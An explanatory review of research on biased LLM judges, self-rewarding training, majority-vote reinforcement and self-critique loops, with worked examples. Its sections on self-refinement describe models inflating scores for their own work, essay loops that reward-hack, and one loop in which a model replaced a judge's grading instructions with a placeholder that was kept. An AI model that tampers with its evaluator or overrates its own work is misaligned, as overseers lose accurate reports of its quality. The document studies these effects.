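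The training method also affected the score, which was 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between pairs of answers for DPO instead of writing answers for the student to imitate. Training on one round of a judge's choices evidently passed on less of its preferences than training on its writing did.

### Judges that favor models with similar errors

A judge can also favor a model that it had no part in training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions by chance, so the measure counts only the excess:

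similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version, agreement means both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by comparing the probabilities the models gave to each option, so two models that make different mistakes don't count as agreeing.

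Nine judges, given no reference answers, marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher. Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

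These judges may have been responding entirely to content, not style. Perplexity depends on both what a text claims and how it is worded, so a judge may favor a low-perplexity answer because its wording is familiar or because the judge rates its claims as correct. For example, a judge that mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia will accept that answer from any model, but it would also have predicted that answer. None of the correlations with perplexity can separate the two explanations.

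Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike. If that continues, using another company's model as the judge will give less protection against this bias.

### Reward models and the styles they favor

Reward models, which developers train to score outputs for reinforcement learning, have stylistic preferences too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five of them on 4,800 answers by a variety of models. The researchers measured how predictable each answer was to each of ten language models, then subtracted the median of the other nine models' figures from each model's figure. This leaves only the predictability specific to that model. An answer that is unusually predictable to Llama 3.1, for example, is presumably written in a style like Llama 3.1's.

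The correlations with reward were mostly weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. All five reward models most favored the style of Qwen2.5-7B, although four of them were built on other models among the ten.

| Reward model | Correlation with its base model's style | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B's style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
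| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |

If reward models simply inherited a preference for text that is predictable to their base model, the first column should have the larger numbers. Fein and colleagues suggest that the preference may come from the training data, in which some models' answers are very common. The analysis doesn't adjust for quality, so answers in Qwen2.5-7B's style might also be preferred because they are better.

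### People like familiar text too

Judges may have learned some of this preference from people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in which human annotators systematically prefer familiar text to novel alternatives. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who partly blame this bias for models' writing becoming less varied after training on human preferences. The preference has limits, though. In the experiment Żatuchin reanalyzed, people usually preferred human-written product descriptions to GPT-4's.

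People's liking for familiar text complicates studies that use human votes as the standard. Wataoka and colleagues measured how much more the judges favored predictable answers than people did. If people also favor such answers beyond their merits, the comparison understates how much the judges overrate them. A judge that matched human votes perfectly would still have the human bias, and so would a model trained on its verdicts.

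### What a matched stand-in subtracts

When Roytburg and colleagues replaced a judge's wrong answer with a matched stand-in, most of the apparent self-preference disappeared. That seems to leave little for a liking for predictable text to explain. But the stand-ins were also written by language models, and a judge may find them nearly as predictable as its own answer. If the two answers are otherwise equally good,

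excess = effect of authorship + liking for predictability × (predictability of own answer − predictability of stand-in)

Suppose a judge ignores authorship. It gives any wrong answer 40 points, plus 10 for each unit by which the answer's log-perplexity is below that of the correct answer. The judge's own wrong answer is 1.2 units below and gets 52 points, and the stand-in is 0.9 units below and gets 49. The excess, which is the difference between the two, is 3 points, although predictability added 12 points to the judge's own answer. If the stand-in were a person's wrong answer that was only 0.1 units below, it would get 41 points and the excess would be 11.

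There is some reason to think that judges find stand-ins predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much more predictable training had made each story to a model. Largely the same stories had become more predictable to the trained OLMo-2 and Zephyr models, which come from different developers, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80. Models also share mistakes, which would make one model's wrong answer predictable to another.

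A small effect of authorship is therefore compatible with a much larger preference for predictable text. The formula also means that the remaining excess, such as Qwen2.5-72B's, could come from predictability, since a judge's own wording is usually the most predictable to it. Some of what the control removed probably came from guessing on hard questions rather than from a preference for familiar text. Measuring the judge's perplexity for its own answer, the stand-in and the correct answer would help separate these explanations.

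Bias toward predictable text is the more worrying of the two biases for self-rewarding training, because a model will find some of its own candidate answers more predictable than others.

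## The theory of training a model on its own judgments

Tests that compare answers by different models don't show which biases matter in self-rewarding training, where one model writes all the answers. If the model gives its own answers a fixed bonus, every score rises by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. A bonus for predictable text can still change the ranking, because it raises the scores of more predictable answers by more.

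Suppose a judge's score has three parts:

score = q + b + λ × log π(answer)

Here q is the answer's true quality, b is a fixed bonus for the judge's own text, and λ sets how strongly the judge favors text to which the model assigns a high probability. Take two answers to the same prompt, with qualities of 0.6 and 0.7 and log-probabilities of −20 and −30. If λ is 0.02, and we leave out b because both answers receive it, the first scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the second scores 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the worse answer gets the higher score.

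The numbers in this example are invented, and any λ above 0.01 would give the same result. Some judges, however, may have a λ close to zero. The OLMo-2 and Zephyr judges, for example, showed at most a weak preference for predictable stories. Still, when two answers are equally good, even a tiny λ determines which one the judge prefers.

Answer length also matters. If the two answers are 20 and 30 tokens long, both have an average log-probability of −1 per token, so their perplexity is the same. A judge that responded to perplexity instead of total probability would then have no bias toward either answer and would pick the better one.

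The bonus for authorship may also vary. A judge that recognizes its own text by certain habits might give a larger bonus to answers that show more of those habits. That extra bonus would not cancel, and it would be hard to distinguish from a preference for predictable text.

### Making likely answers more likely

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyze the extreme case in which the reward is only the log-probability a model assigns to its own answer. They call the effect sharpening, because training shifts probability toward the answers the model already scores highest or assigns the most probability. Their framework also allows a judge's score as the reward, but log-probability is easier to analyze.

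The best policy under a drift penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), so a reward of log π₀(answer) gives

new probability ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(log π₀(answer) / β) = π₀(answer)^(1 + 1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. With β at 1, the exponent is 2, so training squares each probability and rescales.

| Answer | Starting probability | Squared | After training |
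|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Accuracy on this prompt rises from 50% to 66% if A is correct and falls from 30% to 24% if B is correct. The calculation is the same either way because the reward contains no information about which answer is correct. A weaker penalty makes the effect stronger. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 11 and A's probability rises to 0.996.

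The same formula shows what happens with a judge that responds to both quality and predictability. Substituting the three-part score for the reward gives

new probability ∝ π₀(answer)^(1 + λ/β) × exp(q / β)

The bonus b cancels because it multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor. The preference for predictable text remains as a larger exponent, so this judge partly rewards quality and partly sharpens the model's distribution.

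In the example with qualities of 0.6 and 0.7, the worse answer starts out about 22,000 times as probable as the better one, because their log-probabilities differ by 10. With β at 0.1, an unbiased judge would reduce that ratio to about 8,100, but the biased judge raises it to about 60,000.

### Improving without new information

The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that a model can't gain information about the world by training only on its own outputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that sharpening can still help because the model may already contain information that it doesn't use when it writes. If A is the correct answer in the table, the model already gives A the highest probability, yet random sampling returns a wrong answer half the time. Sharpening can reduce those errors without teaching the model any new facts.

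Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, doesn't always find the most probable answer. Suppose an answer can begin with token X, with probability 0.6, or token Y, with probability 0.4. X has three equally likely continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.2. Y has one continuation with probability 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with X and therefore misses the most probable answer.

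Finding a model's most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method is fast for every case, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. A developer can therefore sample many answers, pick the most likely one, and train the model to produce it directly. Once an answer has a probability above 0.5, greedy decoding will always find it, because each of its tokens must also have a probability above 0.5.

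Huang and colleagues tested whether likely answers are also good ones by drawing 50 answers per prompt and keeping the most probable. This was more accurate than a single random draw in every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, it helped at least one model on every task, but it didn't always help.

In some cases, accuracy fell as the number of sampled answers grew. One cause was that some models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, were too weak for their probabilities to be a useful guide. The other was length, because GPT-3.5's most probable answers to grade-school mathematics problems were often short and left out the reasoning it needed. The same length effect can distort the judge's score when that score depends on total probability.

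Training on the selected answers also improved accuracy by 1.8% to 19.2% relative to greedy decoding in four combinations of model and task. Typical gains may be smaller, because the researchers chose combinations that had done well in the selection test and reported the best version from each training run.

They also found that correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. This is weaker evidence than the selection test, because answers to easy problems may be both more probable and more often correct. Sharpening requires the correct answer to be more probable than the wrong answers to the same problem, and the selection test compares answers to one problem at a time.

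### How often the likeliest answer has to appear

Sampling can only reinforce an answer that appears in the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

coverage coefficient = average over prompts of 1 / π₀(likeliest answer)

If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.5, it takes two draws on average to produce it. If the probability is 0.01, it takes 100. For two prompts with these probabilities, the coefficient is the average, (2 + 100) / 2 = 51. A low coefficient means good coverage.

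Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples required grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. The result applies to any method that learns only by sampling answers and observing their probabilities. They also show that actively searching for unusual answers can avoid the problem for some simple kinds of model.

The definition is strict because even the most likely version of a long answer can have a tiny probability. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyze a looser goal that accepts answers almost as probable as the most likely one.

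Coverage depends on how much probability a model gives its most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong. A model that says the capital of Australia is Sydney 90% of the time has excellent coverage, and sharpening will bring that figure closer to 100%. The theory proves that training can lead a model to give its most likely answer, but not that the answer is good.

In the experiments, 50 samples almost always included at least one correct answer. This result is encouraging for open mathematics problems, but less so for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where 50 guesses would usually include the right option. It also doesn't help identify the correct answer among the 50.

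### When checking is easier than writing

A judge may be able to identify correct answers by checking them, not just by looking up their probabilities. For example, a puzzle might ask for 26 using the numbers 3, 4, 6 and 8 once each. There are 7,680 ways to arrange the numbers, the four basic operations and the brackets, so finding a solution can take a long search. Checking 8 × 3 + 6 − 4 takes three steps. A model that can't reliably solve such puzzles might still recognize a solution when it writes one.

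Questions of fact often lack this advantage, because checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as stating it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage as a generation-verification gap. In its simplest form,

gap = accuracy of the answers the judge accepts − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model writes ten answers, four of them correct, then judges them and accepts three correct answers and two wrong ones. Accuracy is 60% among the accepted answers and 40% overall, so the gap is 20 points. If the judge accepted half of each kind, the gap would be zero. If it accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, the gap would be negative and training on its choices would make the model worse.

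Three conditions have to hold for training to help:

- The answers must vary in quality, or the judge has nothing to choose between.
- The judge's verdicts must tend to follow that quality.
- The updated model must reproduce the selected answers faithfully.

The gain in accuracy is then at least the gap minus whatever the update fails to reproduce.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems. The smallest models, such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama 2 7B, had no positive gap under almost every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, the gap grew with the computing power used to train the model, once the researchers adjusted for how much room each model had to improve.

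That result is compatible with the finding that stronger models more often prefer their own wrong answers to another model's correct ones. The judge in this test sorts answers from a single model, and it can do this well while still favoring that model's answers over those of other models.

The evidence on facts is mixed. Most of the models Song and colleagues tested could not improve themselves on tasks that involved retrieving information. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes experiments with invented facts in which a gap between checking a fact and stating it appeared reliably, but only at certain levels of exposure to those facts in training. Presumably a model can't check a fact it has rarely seen in training and can already state one it has seen often.

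Song and colleagues found that even a real gap fell to about zero within a few rounds of training, and that the answers became less varied. The ten-answer example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the model learns to write only answers like the five that the judge accepted, and the judge's standards stay the same. Accuracy rises to 60%, but the judge now accepts everything, so its verdicts can't improve the model further. The judge-truth gap, which is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct, has grown from 10 points to 40.

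An outside check avoids part of this problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that developers should use tasks where software can check the answer, for example by running a program or verifying a formal proof. A judge that shares the model's weights may change its standard as the model changes, but a proof checker's standard stays the same. Software checks only what someone has specified, though, so a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong.

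### What a majority vote rewards

For questions with short final answers, developers can replace the judge with a vote. The model answers a question many times. Every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. This "majority" answer doesn't need more than half of the votes.

Voting can provide a useful signal. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that on three test sets, the majority answer was correct more often than a single answer.

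Majority voting can also succeed where rewarding the most probable text would fail. Suppose a model can reach the correct result through ten different solutions, each with a probability of 0.05, and a wrong result through one solution with a probability of 0.10. The wrong solution is the most probable single text, so it would get the highest reward under log-probability. But the correct result has a total probability of 0.50, so it will usually win the vote.

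He and colleagues prove what repeated training on these votes leads to. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, one complete update with drift penalty β gives

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1 and three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The update multiplies the majority answer's probability, 0.40, by e (about 2.72) to get 1.09. The total is then 1.09 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1.69, so the majority answer's new probability is 1.09 / 1.69 = 0.64. The table shows three rounds of this update.

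| Round | Majority answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is correct and drops from 35% to 4% if the second answer is correct. In both cases, the theorem implies that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1.

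Average accuracy can still improve. Suppose that on six problems out of ten, the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and wins the majority vote, and on the other four it has a probability of 0.2 and loses. The model's average accuracy starts at 38%. If each problem follows the theorem, the model ends up always right on the first six and always wrong on the other four, where it used to be right a fifth of the time. Its average accuracy rises to 60%, the same as that of the original majority vote.

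The theorem also doesn't predict better reasoning, because the relative probabilities of the solutions that reach the majority answer stay the same. If the only two such solutions are a careful one that starts with probability 0.1 and a careless one that starts with 0.3, they finish at 0.25 and 0.75.

### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that the same answer wins every vote. That is reasonable with a very large number of samples, but He and colleagues usually draw eight. If the two most likely answers have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the second will often win a vote among eight samples by chance, and a few such wins early on could give it a permanent lead.

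The second assumption is that training makes progress. The theorem requires only that the majority answer's probability rise in every round. That isn't quite enough, because the probability could rise from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on without ever passing 0.60. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that each update moves the model at least a fixed fraction of the way to the best policy for that round. The stated rate of convergence holds only if every update goes all the way, so real training would usually be slower.

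The proof also assumes that each round starts from the latest model and that the penalty measures drift from that model. If the penalty always measured drift from the original model, the probability in the example would stop at 0.64. Using the original model as a fixed reference protects the model only when the penalty is strong. With β at 0.1, the probability of the majority answer would still rise above 0.999.

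He and colleagues checked the theorem by training separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the samples, stayed the most common throughout, and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps. This supports the theorem under conditions close to its assumptions. Ordinary training covers thousands of problems with far fewer samples for each, and an update for one problem can change the answers to others. In the researchers' larger training runs, accuracy rose at first and later fell.

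Training can fail in ways the theorem doesn't cover when one problem affects another. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already shown that majority voting pushes the most likely answer toward certainty whether or not it is correct. They also point out that a model could earn the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem, since its answers would always agree. The model would have to abandon any original majority answer other than "0", even a correct one. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the majority answer never changes.

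The result extends only partly to other confidence-based rewards. He et al. sketch a similar argument for rewards that are always higher for more probable answers. Self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from uniform, doesn't meet that condition, because a model can make confident predictions at every step and still, by chance, draw an improbable token. Their analysis doesn't cover scores from a judge. Training on those scores would cause the same kind of convergence only to the extent that they follow the model's own probabilities.

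### A guarantee of confidence

Repeating the training with log-probability as the reward has a similar effect. If β is 1 and each round starts from the latest model, every round squares the probabilities again. After three rounds, the answers that began at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 have probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and less than 0.01.

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical guarantee for this kind of repeated training. Their main theorem limits how often the final model fails, where failure means giving too low a probability to its own most likely answer. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital with a probability of 0.99 therefore counts as a success. The researchers acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They expect later rounds to learn efficiently once the model is more consistent, but the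 reward is still the model's own log-probability, so the theorem doesn't show that the model's answers become more accurate.

They also argue that repeated training overcomes a poor starting model. Leaving out some other factors, their limit is

failure rate ≤ (constant / √n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

where n is the number of examples per round and T is the number of rounds. The starting model enters through κ₀, which is its coverage coefficient. As T grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, which seems to remove the influence of the starting model.

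But the first term also depends on the starting model. The researchers define c as the lowest probability that any model in the sequence, including the first, gives to its likeliest answer on any prompt. If the starting model gives its likeliest answer a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, then κ₀ is 100 and √κ₀ is 10. Since c is then at most 0.01, 1/√c is at least 10, and more rounds can't reduce it. For any starting model, 1/√c is at least √κ₀. The formula therefore doesn't establish that repeated training overcomes a poor start, though it may well do so.

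### A comparison with active inference

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare language models with agents that act to make their predictions come true. They draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism reduces the difference between what it predicts and what it senses, either by revising its predictions or by changing its surroundings. Training revises a language model's predictions. The model's outputs also change the world, for example when people publish them online, but those changes mostly don't affect its later training. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this loop by training models on earlier models' outputs or on conversations with users, and they predicted that models would then learn to make the world match their predictions. Self-rewarding training closes a much smaller loop. When the reward favors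 text the model already predicts, the model produces more of it, and its predictions become more accurate without its learning anything about the world. The comparison with self-rewarding training is only an analogy. Kulveit and colleagues ran no experiments, and this sharpening follows from the reward formula whether or not the model has any tendency to act on the world.

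## Repeated self-critique without retraining

In self-refinement, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer without any further training. If its judgment is biased, each rewrite can still move toward text it overrates. In early tests, models' scores for their own work rose while the work hardly improved. Newer models do better, mainly on problems where they can check an answer step by step.

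### Ten rounds of rewriting

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) had six models translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. The first three also solved mathematics problems and wrote texts that had to include about 30 given words.

In each of ten rounds, the model listed the errors in its latest version, rewrote it and scored the rewrite. The rewrite replaced the old version only if it scored higher. A translation starts at 0 and loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. The measure of bias is

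bias = average of (model's score for its own text − true score)

For most translations, the "true" score came from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba examples from before and after the ten rounds.

| Model | Its own score | Human score | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
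| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

By the end, all three models rated their own translations as nearly perfect, while the human scores had barely changed. Gemini's starting scores imply a bias of 8.4, not 9.62, but the increase is large either way. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one annotator and 50 examples.

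One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human scored the translation −11. GPT-4 then rewrote it twice, changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated". Both rewrites still described four rats that developed diabetes. GPT-4's score rose to −10 and then to 0, while the human score fell to −12 and then returned to −11.

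GPT-4 did much better with outside feedback. Xu and colleagues used InstructScore, a separate model that compared each translation with a human translation and marked the location, type and severity of the errors without correcting them. After two rewrites, GPT-4's translation read "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic", and its human score was −1. GPT-4's Yoruba was apparently good enough to fix the sentence, but it had not detected the errors on its own. The feedback also improved translations by GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini, as measured by BLEURT.

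Without outside feedback, the translations became more fluent and easier to understand, as measured by another scoring program, but not more accurate. A preference for predictable text would produce this result, though Xu and colleagues didn't measure perplexity. The bias of Llama 2 70B leveled off after the fifth round, while that of the smaller 7B and 13B versions kept growing.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did improve on the word-inclusion task. It included every required word in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% of its drafts by the fifth round, then stopped improving. During those rounds, its estimate of its own progress rose much faster than its actual progress.

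These figures don't isolate self-preference, because a judge that reads Yoruba poorly might overrate anyone's translation. To test whether models prefer their own style, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini score 100 translations by a separate translation system, then paraphrase them and score the paraphrases. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the originals. The paraphrases were worse than the originals according to BLEURT, but all three models rated them higher. A preference for their own style would explain this, but so would misreading a sentence the same way when paraphrasing and grading it.

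### How random errors raise the score

A rule that keeps only higher-scoring rewrites raises scores even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose every draft of a translation deserves −15, and the judge's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. After ten rewrites, the recorded score is the highest of 11, which on average is about 1.6 standard deviations above −15, or roughly −8.7. The score has risen by about 6.3 points on average, although the translation is no better.

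GPT-4's score for its Yoruba translations rose by 6.4 points, so random errors of this size could account for most of the growth in its bias. They would account for less if GPT-4 makes similar errors on similar drafts, which is likely when only a few words change. Selecting rewrites by score also can't explain the bias of 8.06 at the start, before GPT-4 had rejected any.

The same rule can make harmful changes look like improvements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case in which the judge's errors average zero and their standard deviation equals the harm a change does. If a rewrite makes an answer 2 points worse and the standard deviation is also 2, the loop accepts the rewrite only when the judge overrates it by more than 2 points, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the judge overrates it by 3.05 points on average, so the accepted rewrites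 appear to gain about 1 point when they have lost 2.

Selecting rewrites by score still helps if the scores partly reflect quality. If half of the variation in scores comes from real differences in quality, a rewrite that scores 4 points above the mean is, on average, 2 points better than the mean.

Scoring the final version again is one way to separate random errors from favoritism. The judge's new errors are independent of the favorable ones that got the rewrite accepted, so a score inflated only by chance should fall. A steady preference, such as one for fluent text, would still inflate the new score, so detecting it requires an outside measure such as the human scores. Selecting the best of many separate answers can also inflate a judge's approval, as *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports for programming problems.

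Selection can also exploit faults in the scoring software. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which a model replaced a judge's grading instructions with a placeholder. The software kept the change because its default score of 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores.

### An essay loop that keeps every rewrite

Scores can also inflate when the loop doesn't select among outputs. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) began with 23 college application essays written by people. One model was both writer and judge. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality and suggested improvements. The writer then produced a new version, which always replaced the old one. After five rewrites, people with a background in the humanities scored the essays on the same criteria.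 Three people read each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the preceding conversation. Those scores stayed close to the human ones. If GPT-3.5 simply overrated its own prose, these scores should have been inflated too, so the inflation seems to have come from the conversation.

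The researchers then varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When the writer and judge both saw one round, or both saw three, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. However, each condition had only 23 essays, so the nonsignificant gap may not be smaller than the significant ones.

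In one published example, GPT-3.5's critique of an essay about leading a school team recommended deeper reflection. The next version added two sentences at the end about how the experience had shaped the student's leadership, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. When the writer then returned the essay unchanged, the judge lowered the depth score to 8 and the detail score from 9 to 7, so some of its scoring was random.

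### What newer models fail to notice

More recent models still have difficulty identifying their own mistakes. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. The models could revise their answers up to four times, either unaided or with a list of the requirements they had missed.

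| Model | First answer | Revised unaided | Revised with missed requirements listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it had the full checklist but had to identify the missed requirements itself. This suggests that models can often fix a fault when given the criteria to check. The score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers based most of the checklists on reference answers, and some items may have given away part of the solution.

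Revision can also lower accuracy by spoiling correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and found that accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The change depends on how often the model is right to begin with:

change in accuracy = share wrong at first × recovery rate − share right at first × harm rate

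The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89.3% of the reading questions correctly. Its recovery rate was 35% and its harm rate only 5.4%, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it started with far more correct answers than wrong ones. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 50%, it would have gained about 15 points.

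Large gains can partly reflect a low starting score. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on the mathematics problems, but it began at only 17.4%, far below its usual score on them. Revision may simply have given it a second chance to work the problems out.

Incorrect drafts can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't favor them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models an incorrect draft solution and told them to check it and then write a new solution. Most of the drafts came from other models. On ten hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% without a draft to 18% with one. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%.

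The researchers studied the cause with a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After seeing a wrong attempt, models produced new attempts that were closer to it in structure than those written from scratch. Labeling the attempt as wrong didn't remove the effect. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell, while a majority vote among separate answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew.

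*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that a majority vote among several revised answers filters out many cases where a single revision makes a correct answer wrong.

### Where self-critique works

Self-critique is most useful when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. One revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

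Revision also helped on many other tasks, though usually less. Across a set of varied reasoning tasks, the average gain correlated at 0.65 with two AI judges' ratings of how easy the answers were to check. In the word game Codenames, which has no single correct answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its original clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse.

Mathematical proofs also allow step-by-step checking. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write a proof, list its errors and gaps, and revise it. They accepted the proof only after it passed five checks in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad this way. In an independent test, the same models scored only 21% to 38% when each wrote 32 solutions and chose the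 best. Some of the improvement probably came from extra computation, because Gemini usually used up its whole reasoning allowance on the first draft and each further step gave it a new allowance.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured how strict such checks need to be. They tested three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of them with extra training in mathematics, on checking 300 proofs. A jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic decided which proofs were correct. The standard version checked each proof eight times and still accepted 31.6% of the wrong ones when all eight verdicts had to agree. Under the same rule, the two math-trained versions accepted 12.4% and 4.5%. When all 16 of their verdicts had to agree, they accepted 1.1%.

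This strict rule also rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tolerated these rejections because a rejected proof can still be revised, while accepting a wrong proof ends the search. At the 2026 Olympiad, the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

Requiring many verdicts to agree removes errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but not errors that all the judges share. One of the 300 proofs relied on an invalid symmetry argument, yet all 24 verdicts from the three Nemotron versions gave it full marks. At the Olympiad, the system's own checks put its total at about 32 points because they gave too much credit for two failed solutions. The jury of other companies' models later put the total at about 32 too, so this error wasn't specific to Nemotron judging its own work.

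## Training experiments that reward a model's own confidence

Self-refinement leaves a model's weights unchanged, but researchers have also trained models by reinforcement learning with the model's own confidence as the only reward, without correct answers or written verdicts. These experiments are the most direct test of whether self-evaluation leads to good outputs or only to likely ones, because the reward is roughly or exactly how predictable an output is to the model. In most of them, accuracy rises at first, sometimes as much as in training on correct answers, then falls while confidence stays high or keeps growing.

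### Ways to measure confidence

Suppose an answer has n tokens, to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ as it wrote them. The simplest reward is the probability of the whole answer:

sequence probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This favors short answers, an advantage that averaging removes:

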